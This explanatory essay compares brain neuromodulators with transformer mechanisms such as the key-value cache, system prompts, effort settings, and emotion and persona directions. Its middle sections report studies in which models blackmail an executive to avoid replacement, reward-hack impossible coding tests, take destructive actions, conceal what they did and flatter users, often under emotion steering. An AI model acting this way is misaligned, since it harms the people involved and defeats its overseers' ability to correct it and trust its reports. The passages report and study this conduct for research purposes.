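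A gate can stay open for a long time if successive tokens keep giving it similar input. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a design that passes each token through the same block six times, with a gate that controls how much each pass changes the token's representation. The gate was open at much the same tokens on every pass, so it mainly followed the token's identity rather than a state that built up over time. By contrast, in networks that use gates to control writing to a lasting memory, the memory persists even if the gate's setting does not.

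An ordinary transformer already has a lasting store, the key-value cache. Tuomi removed the shared component at eight consecutive positions and left all later positions alone. The model's predictions 32 tokens later still changed, by about 16% as much as at the altered positions. Since only the cache links those positions, the change had lasted in the cache and not in the gates.

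## System prompts and effort settings

A transformer's key-value cache can carry a change through a whole conversation. Developers rely on this when they write a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation, such as an instruction to answer briefly or to act as a tutor for ten-year-olds. Many newer models also have an effort setting, which developers can adjust for each request to control how much the model thinks and acts before it finishes. Both affect everything that follows, so they look more like a lasting brain state than a gate that opens for one token.

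### How a system prompt reaches later tokens

A system prompt's keys and values stay in the cache like those of any other text, so in the basic transformer design every later token can attend to the prompt at every layer. Different attention heads can take different information from it, much as receptors vary in their response to the same chemical.

The prompt's stored keys and values don't fade, but they compete for attention with more tokens as the conversation grows. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, and every token in the text matches a head's query equally well. The prompt gets half of that head's attention after 50 tokens of conversation, 5% after 950 and 0.5% after 9,950. If each prompt token has a match score 3 points higher than each conversation token, it gets e³ (about 20) times as much attention. The prompt then gets 51% of the attention after 950 tokens and 9% after 9,950. A relevant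 instruction can therefore stay influential for a long time. In an animal, by contrast, the effect of a neuromodulator fades even if nothing else happens.

| | Neuromodulator | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Cells with the right receptors near the point of release | All later tokens, at every layer |
| Duration | Usually seconds to minutes, sometimes hours | As long as it stays in the context |
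| Decay | Fades by itself | Does not fade, but competes with later text |
| Content | A concentration | Anything that text can express |

A system prompt differs from a neuromodulator most in its content. It is not a low-dimensional signal, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens. It also mixes modulation with ordinary information. An instruction to be brief changes how the model handles every later question, while a company's refund policy is a fact to look up, and the model processes both through the same attention keys and values. A system prompt also fails the self-control criterion, because a developer normally writes it.

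### Deleting the prompt in mid-conversation

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to talk like a pirate, and an experimenter deletes it after ten exchanges. If the experimenter removes only the prompt's own keys and values, later tokens can no longer attend to it. But the network computed the keys and values of the ten exchanges while the prompt was visible, so they may still carry traces of it. (The experimenter should keep the very first token, since many models rely on it to absorb spare attention.)

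If the experimenter also recomputes the cache from the remaining text, the system prompt can affect the model only through the replies it has already shaped. A model that has answered ten times as a pirate will probably carry on, because it has learned to continue text in keeping with what came before. But an instruction never to discuss prices is lost if nobody has asked about prices yet.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, ran a similar comparison with an injected state instead of a prompt. Ferrara added a direction associated with pain, sadness or fear to the activations of two small models while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer. The models then had to report whether anything had changed, and Ferrara did not add the direction to the tokens of the report. In one condition, Ferrara rebuilt the cache with the direction applied to the task and the answer. In the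 other, the models had only the plain text.

The reports were the same in both conditions in at least about 99% of trials, but mostly because the models reported no change in either. The caches did differ. Ferrara trained a small add-on to each model to name the injected state from transcripts with identical wording in every condition, and it named the state correctly on all the held-out tasks. The cache can therefore hold a state that appears nowhere in the text, even if the model does not normally report it. A deleted prompt would probably leave a subtler trace than an injected direction.

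Developers face a practical version of this problem when they change a system prompt partway through a conversation. The system prompt comes at the beginning of the text, so editing it changes the keys and values of everything after it, and the program has to recompute them. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Anthropic advises developers to add the new instruction as a later message instead.

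For one recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, editing the system prompt also affects the model's earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, each stored block of thinking is valid only with the system prompt, tools and messages that preceded it. If a developer edits any of these and sends the old thinking back, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the system drop the affected blocks. The model then continues without that reasoning, and the old prompt can influence it only through the model's earlier visible replies and tool calls.

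### A questionnaire for GPT-4

Text can also induce something that looks like a mood. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how anxious a person feels at the moment. It has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. In people, a total of up to 37 counts as little or no anxiety, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety.

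The researchers compared GPT-4's answers with no added text, after a first-person account of a traumatic event, and after such an account followed by a relaxation exercise. They used five accounts and five exercises, each about 300 words long.

| Text before each statement | Average score | Lowest and highest average for one text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | |
| Traumatic account | 67.8 | 61.6 (accident), 77.2 (military) |
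| Traumatic account, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | 35.6 (exercise written by GPT), 54 (winter scene) |

Neutral text raised the scores less than any traumatic account did and lowered them less than any relaxation exercise did. The content of the texts therefore affected the scores, not just their presence.

The experiment did not test whether the change lasts. The researchers sent each of the 20 statements in a separate request and included the traumatic account every time. In the relaxation condition, the exercise came right after the account, so the score of 44.4 was a response to both texts at once rather than a mood that had partly worn off. Ben-Zion and colleagues write that they use "anxiety" metaphorically. They tested one version of GPT-4 from 2023, at a temperature of 0. A University of Zurich news article on the study leaves open how the effect would develop in longer conversations.

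### Longer conversations and unrelated tasks

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) did use longer conversations in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer, in one version seven times in a row with neutral wording. Another model then rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

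The build-up may occur simply because the model rereads all the earlier rejections and its own apologies at each turn, and a more desperate reply fits best after several apologies. This would be positive feedback through the transcript, somewhat like the way serotonin helps keep the roundworm's serotonin neurons active.

The model's training matters as well as the text. Soligo and colleagues had six models continue the same replies to the puzzles, cut off after 20 tokens, before any emotional wording. The chat version of Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for Gemma before post-training and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. Training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated responses across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%. Reassuring words in the prompt helped less: in three-turn conversations they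 lowered the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more.

A person's mood also affects activities unrelated to its cause. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested language models for this effect with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money overall. Before the game, each model wrote an imagined scene to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the context throughout the game.

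On average, the emotions did not significantly affect how well four small models played, whereas in an earlier human study mood affected how quickly players began to win. In the simplest of three agent designs, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003), but it made GPT-oss-20b settle later. Neither change reliably made later decisions better or worse.

Emotional prompts also have mixed effects on accuracy. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually change accuracy only slightly, by amounts that vary with the task, model and emotion. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found a large effect on GPT-5, whose score on a medical test fell from 6.53 to 3.98 with emotional language, but DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern. If emotional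 text put models into a common state, as a rise in noradrenaline might, its effects should be more consistent, although neuromodulators also affect individuals differently.

Emotional text also lacks a natural recovery, because it stays in the context at full strength. Engineers can add one by keeping a separate number for the agent's emotional state and updating it at each turn:

state ← a × state + (1 − a) × emotion in the latest message

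With a = 0.8, a single upsetting message has about 11% of its original effect ten turns later. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports that with a simple update of this general kind, an agent's emotional tone stayed altered for a time after hostile messages and then recovered. A version that recalculated the emotion from scratch at every turn showed neither effect.

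### The role-playing objection

A sceptic would say that GPT-4 was only following cues about how a character would answer. The traumatic accounts were in the first person and were followed by a question about how "I" feel, so high anxiety is the natural continuation. A direct instruction produces much the same result. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, GPT-4 wrote more negative messages when told to mimic an anxious state than a non-anxious one. Ben-Zion himself said in a 2025 Marketplace interview, *AI chatbots mimic human anxiety study finds*, that models mirror people because they learn from human text.

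Someone who finds the comparison with neuromodulation useful could accept all this and reply that a cue making a model play an anxious character still acts like a state if it also changes how the model gambles or reads medical notes. This reply is sound, but it makes the claim depend on tests with unrelated tasks, and the effects in those tests are small or inconsistent.

Another reply is that a model's response depends on more than the cues, since Soligo and colleagues found that the same text affects differently trained models differently. A sceptic can answer that post-training gives each model a different default character, and that Gemma's copes badly with failure. Both descriptions predict the same text, so more questionnaires will not show which is right. Questionnaires can also miss real effects. Ferrara's models did not report the pain direction, but it still changed their choices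 in a separate task. Measurements inside the network are more informative, both for emotions and for the way long conversations can draw a model away from its default persona.

### Effort levels

An effort setting avoids the problem of content because it is a choice among a few levels. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five for recent Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most models default to high, and two default to medium. The setting affects the model's thinking, visible text and tool calls, such as searches or commands to run a program. At low effort, a model tends to make fewer tool calls, combine operations and start without explaining its plan. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, is also more likely to skip a check or stop early in long agent tasks. At high effort, models may make more tool calls and describe their plans and changes in more detail. At the highest levels, Anthropic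 saw Claude Fable 5.2 start additional agents to review its own work, which the previous version had not done on the same tasks.

Other companies offer similar controls under different names. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation for a programming library, lists equivalents for models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. However, the same level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models, as Anthropic notes for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

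The effort setting appears to work through the context, as a system prompt does. Anthropic warns that changing it for a whole request can invalidate the cache, because the level "shapes the rendered prompt", the full text that the system assembles for the model. On some models, a developer can instead change the level mid-conversation by adding a short system message, which leaves the earlier cache intact. The model presumably learned during training how to respond to each level. If so, the setting is a very short system prompt whose meaning comes from training. It has almost no content, but it can influence every later token until someone changes it.

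The effort setting can also override ordinary instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 usually answers without thinking first when the prompt includes a request to do so. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 still thought at medium effort or above despite such a request, so developers have to lower the effort level instead.

### Who controls the thinking

Earlier Claude models let a developer set a budget of thinking tokens. Newer ones use what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model determines when and how long to think. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* says that developers no longer set a thinking budget, although they can still cap the total output, including thinking. The effort level affects how readily the model thinks. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model at low effort skips thinking for simple tasks but still thinks about sufficiently hard problems. A system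 prompt can also raise or lower the threshold for thinking.

Developers have gained this control but lost direct control of randomness. Claude Fable 5.1 does not allow a temperature other than 1.0, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5.1*. The guide for Claude Fable 5.2 tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings that restrict sampling to the more probable tokens. OpenAI's o1 already ran at a fixed temperature of 1. Google's Gemini 3, released in late 2025, still accepted other values, but Google advised developers to keep the default of 1.0.

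At T = 1, the program samples from the network's probabilities unchanged. Any change in randomness must then come from inside the network, for example from entropy neurons or the text of the model's own thinking. In bandit games, temperature hardly changed how models explored, while reasoning often did, so fixing the temperature probably limits exploration only a little.

| Control in Claude Fable 5.2 | Who sets it |
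|---|---|
| Temperature | Anthropic, at the default |
| System prompt | The developer |
| Effort level | The developer, with changes possible in mid-conversation |
| Limit on total output | The developer |
| When to think, and how much | The model, within the limit on output |
| When to call a tool | The model, if the developer allows tools |

The developer and the model therefore share control of effort. The developer chooses an effort level according to cost and speed, and the model adjusts its thinking to the difficulty of each problem. The model's adjustment meets the self-control criterion and is somewhat tied to its goal, because harder tasks get more work. But the effort level is not a set point, because it does not specify an amount of thinking to which the model returns after doing too much or too little. A separate option, the task budget, comes closer because it gives the model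 an advisory number of tokens for a long task so that it can regulate its own token use.

### Effort and arousal

Like arousal, the effort setting is one simple variable that changes many kinds of behaviour at once, and more of it is not always better. Anthropic warns that max effort can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some simpler tasks. Adaptive gain theory similarly predicts that focus is best at an intermediate level of noradrenaline.

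Arousal and effort settings differ in their known effects. Arousal alters how strongly neurons respond, so a sleepy animal may miss a sound. A model at low effort still processes every input token through every layer. The main change is that it produces fewer thinking tokens and takes fewer actions, so effort is closer to the time and work a person is willing to put into a problem. Arousal also changes involuntarily, such as after a loud noise or a bad night's sleep, whereas an effort level stays where the developer set it.

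Effort could still change gain inside the network, because later tokens can attend to the effort level in the context. Researchers could test this by giving an open-weight model the same question at low and high effort and comparing its activations before it writes any tokens. If high effort made many units respond more strongly to the same words, effort would resemble arousal in its mechanism too. If the activations differed only in a few features that predict a longer answer, effort would be better understood as an instruction.

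## Emotion directions

Researchers look for something like a mood in a language model by searching for directions, which are vectors in activation space associated with a concept or trait, in this case an emotion. They test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs. Emotion directions are a promising candidate for a counterpart to neuromodulators because changing one number, the amount of the direction in the residual stream, can alter behaviour in very different tasks.

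### From stories to directions

The most detailed study, Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's leading models at the time. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. In each story a character feels the emotion, but the researchers told the model not to name it.

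The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. The direction for an emotion is then

direction = average over stories about that emotion − average over all 171 emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, and the averages were (5, 2) for "joyful", (5, −1) for "sad" and (5, −1) for "lonely". The overall average is (5, 0), and subtracting it gives the directions (0, 2), (0, −1) and (0, −1). This removes the 5, which might only reflect that the text is a story. As a further precaution, the researchers removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

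The directions respond to more than keywords. In one test, a user reports having taken Tylenol (paracetamol), and only the dose differs between versions of the message. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" direction becomes more active just before the reply and the "calm" direction becomes less active.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the axes along which the 171 directions differ most. The first accounts for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, the first axis correlates at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second at 0.66 with arousal (how intense it is).

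The second axis and the bodily state that noradrenaline helps to regulate are both called arousal, but the shared name is weak evidence that they are related. The axis sorts emotion concepts, with "outraged" towards one end and "nostalgic" towards the other. A model can represent outrage as intense without responding more strongly to its inputs, just as a person can read about panic and stay calm.

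Much of this structure is already in the statistics of words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) followed the same procedure with twelve emotions but replaced the language model's activations with averages of fixed word vectors. The averages matched stories on new topics to the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Being able to read an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

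*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) also found the valence axis in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, repeating the extraction with 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell does not count the arousal result as a replication, because it held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median arousal correlation fell to 0.43. This version of Gemma had no assistant training, so it must have acquired this geometry by learning to predict text.

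In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) instead had models classify the emotions in Reddit comments. The layout of emotions matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

### Steering preferences

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured Claude's preferences. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every pair, presented in both orders. They used the logits for the two answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

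Activities that activated "blissful" tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). The researchers then steered with each of 35 emotions on half of the activities and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after a 212-point rise and 15% of the time after a 303-point fall. Emotions with stronger correlations in the first test also tended to have larger effects when steered (r = 0.85).

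This is good evidence that the directions influence choices, but it is not evidence of a mood. The researchers steered only on the tokens that described certain activities, so the direction worked like a label attached to one option. A mood that raised the appeal of every activity equally would leave the Elo scores unchanged.

### Blackmail and impossible tests

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) also describes a test with broader steering, in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. According to the paper, the released model rarely behaves this way.

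In a second set of experiments, the model was given programming tasks it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to sum a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The model could admit that the task was impossible or write code that passed the tests by a trick, which researchers call reward hacking. In the table, a strength of 0.05 means the added vector was 5% as long as the average residual stream at that layer.

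| Test and steering strength | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking, list task, 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward hacking, seven tasks, 0.1 | Not given | About 70% | About 5% | About 10% | About 65% |

The effects depend on more than whether an emotion is positive or negative. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail. Moderate steering towards anger raised it, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail. In a separate test, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users or accept their delusions, while steering away from them made it harsher.

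When the researchers reduced "calm", the model's reasoning filled with capital letters and outbursts. When they increased "desperate", the model cheated about as often as it had with "calm" reduced, but in some cases its reasoning read as composed and methodical. A direction can influence behaviour without showing in the text, which is one reason Anthropic proposes monitoring such directions. Without steering, "desperate" rose as the model repeatedly failed a task and fell once a trick had passed the tests, somewhat like a regulated variable.

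### Steering open models

Emotion directions can also steer much smaller models, though the text often becomes less coherent. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) tested nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Steering raised the target emotion in all nine, and a separate emotion classifier confirmed the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. Jeong then increased the steering strength from 0.005 to 0.05 and used another language model to rate how unpredictable the output was.

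| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Output at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 47.5 | 41.4 | Coherent |
| Gemma 3 1B, chat version | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repeats the same words |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat version | 40.8 | 958.8 | Incoherent, with some Chinese words |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base version | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Incoherent |

The low figure for Gemma 3 is misleading, because text that repeats "contentment" is easy to predict. Size does not explain the pattern, since GPT-2, the smallest model, tolerated steering and the much larger Llama model did not. Jeong added the direction at every layer, so the additions built up through the network. Claude's tolerance of a strength of 0.05 therefore does not show that it tolerates steering better than these models.

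*Gemotions*, an informal project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried to repeat the blackmail test with Google's Gemma 4 31B and found a much weaker effect than Anthropic did. In 100 trials per condition, the model blackmailed 86% of the time without steering, 89% when steered toward "desperate", 91% when steered away from "calm" and 82% when steered toward "calm". All the changes were in the expected direction, but even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, could plausibly be chance (p is about 0.06). The starting rate of 86% also left little room for an increase.

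Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models as they played versions of classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They derived the emotion directions from people's descriptions of emotional events and added them at every token in the middle third of the layers. The models' choices shifted, but often unstably, and sometimes the opposite way from people's.

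They also checked whether steering changed the emotion that Qwen 2.5 models reported. They steered each of the 88 layers in the series separately, at a range of strengths. At the best strength, steering made "anger" the leading answer in 29 layers but "fear" in only seven. Steering with an emotion direction thus affects many models, but its effects on Claude were unusually large and orderly.

### Emotions or situations

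Even in Claude, the directions may not represent emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that they may partly capture how the model represents situations, such as being an agent that is running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction derived from stories about desperation would partly track the situation. Steering with it would then work to the extent that it correlates with the model's representation of the situation.

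Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, positive emotion directions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and negative ones made it less likely. Directions for careful personality traits, such as "perfectionist", also reduced destructive actions. In other tests, the "desperate" direction became more active before reward hacking. Peiris thinks all these results occur because the model acts in whatever way fits its situation, and different situations happen to have different emotional associations.

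A defender of the emotional reading could say that people also act rashly when confident and cheat when desperate. Peiris replies that the hypothesis is hard to disprove if any emotion may have any effect. Peiris's better example is a model that was asked for a proof it could not find. Activation along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. This is not decisive, because a person who believes a wrong proof is also satisfied.

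The two readings lead to different predictions about episodes in which the model hid what it had done, for example with code that erased itself. Anthropic reported that features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but reported no results for emotion directions. If activation along the emotion directions stayed flat while those features were active, that would support the situational reading.

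The answer matters because the modulation criterion rules out signals that carry content. A direction that represents "no legitimate way to finish this task" carries content, even if its effects spread widely. There is too little evidence for either reading to determine whether the directions meet the criterion.

### The emotion at the current token

Emotion directions differ from a neuromodulator in when they are active. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions track the emotion most relevant to the current token and the upcoming text, and found no persistent emotional state belonging to the assistant.

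In one conversation, for example, "calm" was almost inactive while the model read a user's frantic message and became active as the model began a measured reply. In the blackmail test, "desperate" first followed the executive's desperation, jumping when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It then followed Alex's desperation, rising again when Alex reasoned about having only seven minutes left and dropping when Alex went back to ordinary email.

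The model has one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for the emotions of the other party. Neither set is specific to the assistant. The researchers found nearly the same arrangement when they relabelled the user and the assistant as "Person 1" and "Person 2".

The researchers also searched directly for a lasting state. They wrote dialogues that began by describing a character's emotion, which the character then expressed, hid or had no occasion to mention. They trained a classifier to identify the emotion, out of 15, from the model's activations during the character's lines. On held-out dialogues it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing.

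The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues rather than a lasting state, because it responded only weakly to ordinary documents and the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content. A persistent state could still exist in a form the method misses, such as a non-linear pattern or information in the stored keys and values.

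Post-training made the "brooding" and "gloomy" directions more active just before the model's replies, and the "playful" and "enthusiastic" directions less active. The changes were similar for neutral and distressing questions (r = 0.90). This shift is a kind of emotional baseline, but it is fixed in the weights, so it does not vary as a signal would.

### How far an emotion carries forward

Some findings do show an emotion outlasting the words that caused it. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages from a user married for ten years. One said things had been "really hard" lately and the other said "really good", and both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In early layers, the difference between the messages along the "happy" direction had almost disappeared by the shared sentence. In late layers, a small difference lasted through that sentence and became large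 at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

Activity at that colon also predicts the tone of the reply. For eight prompts, the researchers compared the activity of the directions at the colon with their average over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The correlation was 0.87, compared with only 0.59 for the punctuation mark at the end of the user's message. The model therefore seems to prepare an emotional tone before it writes anything. But 20 tokens is about one sentence, so this result does not show that the model has a longer-lasting state like a mood.

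An earlier study, *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025), followed the signal for longer. Zhang and Zhong gave Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B emotional messages in the style of Reddit posts and trained a classifier to identify each message's emotion from the model's activations at later points in its reply. The signal weakened over 400 tokens but remained detectable for hundreds of them. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

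This gradual decline resembles the clearance of a neuromodulator, but the classifier could simply have picked up the subject and tone of the reply itself. A reply to an angry user may try to calm that person for several paragraphs, whereas a reply to good news may offer only brief congratulations. Ruling this out would have required placing identical replies after different messages. The wording is identical in the marriage example, and there the difference was small until the model was about to answer. Zhang and Zhong also tracked the user's emotion, which a helpful assistant has reason to remember whether or not it has an emotional state of its own.

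### From steering to a broadcast state

The steering results invite the conclusion that a model has a broadcast emotional state, much as a brain has a level of noradrenaline. The argument runs as follows:

1. Adding one emotion direction at many tokens changes behaviour in many kinds of task.
2. A single signal that changes behaviour so widely acts as a broadcast signal.
3. The same direction is active when nobody steers the model, and its activity goes with the same kinds of behaviour.
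4. Therefore, the model normally has a broadcast emotional state.

The first premise is well supported for Claude and partly supported for smaller models. The second is a fair description of steering. There is also evidence for the third. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, the "desperate" direction was generally more active in those that led to more blackmail.

The conclusion still does not follow, because in a steering experiment the researcher supplies the broadcast by adding the same vector at token after token, whatever the model is reading or writing. The experiment shows that the rest of the network would respond to a sustained signal, but not that the network ever produces one. The third premise does not show this either, because a direction can be active at the right moments without staying active between them.

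A drug trial has the same limitation. If a drug that mimics noradrenaline makes people more alert, their brains must have receptors for it. The trial alone does not show whether, when or for how long the brain releases noradrenaline. Biologists need recordings of the locus coeruleus to find that out. The equivalent recordings in Claude are the measurements without steering, which show activity changing from one phrase to the next.

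The argument is right about breadth within a single token. An emotion direction in the residual stream reaches every later layer without a researcher's intervention. Sampling temperature and most gates don't reach as widely. But no one has shown that the model produces a signal that stays at a similar level across many tokens.

A fairer test would steer briefly and then stop, as Flavell and colleagues did with the roundworm's serotonin neurons. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering can have effects well after it ends. In one case, it changed the format of a final answer that followed a stretch of reasoning. But the paper does not establish whether a hidden state carries the effect forward or the model simply stays consistent with the text it has already written.

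### Rebuilding a state by attention

The best reply to this objection is that a transformer does not need to keep an emotion continuously active, because attention can retrieve it from the key-value cache when it matters. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model could track the assistant's emotional state this way, reconstructing at each step what a brain maintains with recurrent activity and neuromodulators. If a reconstructed emotion affects behaviour in the same way as a maintained one, it may seem arbitrary to call only the maintained one a state.

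A chemical has one level at each place, and that level decays over time. Each attention head instead reads its own weighted average of the values stored at earlier tokens. Suppose the stored "desperate" level is 1 at one earlier token and 0 at 99 others. A head that gives that token half its attention reads a level of 0.5, while a head that spreads its attention evenly reads 0.01. Like a system prompt, the stored level does not fade, so the first head could still read 0.5 a thousand tokens later if it still gave that token half its attention.

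The reply therefore accounts for persistence fairly well, but less well for breadth. A neuromodulator reaches the cells around its point of release whether or not it is relevant to what they are doing, so a person who has had terrible news may remain sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Attention retrieves an emotion only to the extent that the current query matches it, so different heads can read different levels of it at the same moment. A model that rebuilds its state this way should show strong emotional effects where the earlier event is relevant and weak ones elsewhere. The small and inconsistent effects of induced emotions on the Iowa Gambling Task fit this prediction but do not prove it.

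Evidence is mixed on how much the cache alone influences what the model writes. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and this guides everything it writes next. The cache can clearly carry an influence forward. Ferrara's injected states also left a readable trace in the cache, even when the wording was identical.

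But *VERS* (2026) found that such traces may do very little. The researchers steered reasoning models only at paragraph breaks, which reduced expressions of doubt. They then ran each finished answer, unchanged, through the model with and without steering. Steering greatly changed the probability of the token right after a break. It could affect all the other tokens only through the cache, and their probabilities hardly changed. Yet the effect of steering did not fade over a long answer, presumably because the researchers renewed it at every break.

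A researcher could repeat the double run with an emotion direction. They could steer with "desperate" for one paragraph, stop, and give the model an unrelated task, keeping the earlier words identical in both runs. If the model's choices still differed between runs, the cache would be carrying something like a mood. If they did not, emotional behaviour would persist mainly because of the visible text.

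Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, sets a higher standard. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation together. Goldenberg argues that Claude's emotion representations alter its output without such a reorganisation. Rebuilding an emotion from the cache would meet this standard only if it also changed how the model processed later tokens.

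Emotion directions are more like neuromodulators than sampling temperature or an effort setting is, in that the model itself determines how active they are. They also have some connection to values, since they predict and influence which activities the model prefers. But they respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters too, so their activity often reflects someone else's needs, whereas a hunger hormone signals the needs of the body that produces it.

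## Persona directions

A persona direction represents what kind of speaker is producing the text. It can represent a single trait, such as honesty or a tendency to flatter, or a whole character, such as a pirate or a consultant. Activation along an emotion direction reflects what the speaker feels at one point in the text and changes from one phrase to the next, but a character trait should last much longer. If activation along a persona direction held steady through a conversation and affected many kinds of behaviour, it would be a good counterpart to the tonic activity of a neuromodulatory nucleus.

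### Contrasting prompts

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this come prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The researchers run the model on both and compare its activations:

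persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The component of later activations along this vector indicates how strongly the model is expressing the trait. Researchers can also steer with the vector.

A flattering answer and a frank one use different words, so the vector may partly reflect the wording. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoided this problem by running Qwen2.5-14B over the same answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in activations therefore came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas and kept the four main dimensions of difference in each. Across subject areas, these dimensions overlapped 657 times as much as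 random directions would, so the model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whether the subject is code or sport.

### Steering during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can unintentionally change a model's character. Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to detect such changes and proposed preventative steering to limit them. They add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the vector already makes the model flatter people, training on flattering examples shifts the weights less towards flattery. Similarly, the body makes less of some hormones when a person takes them as drugs.

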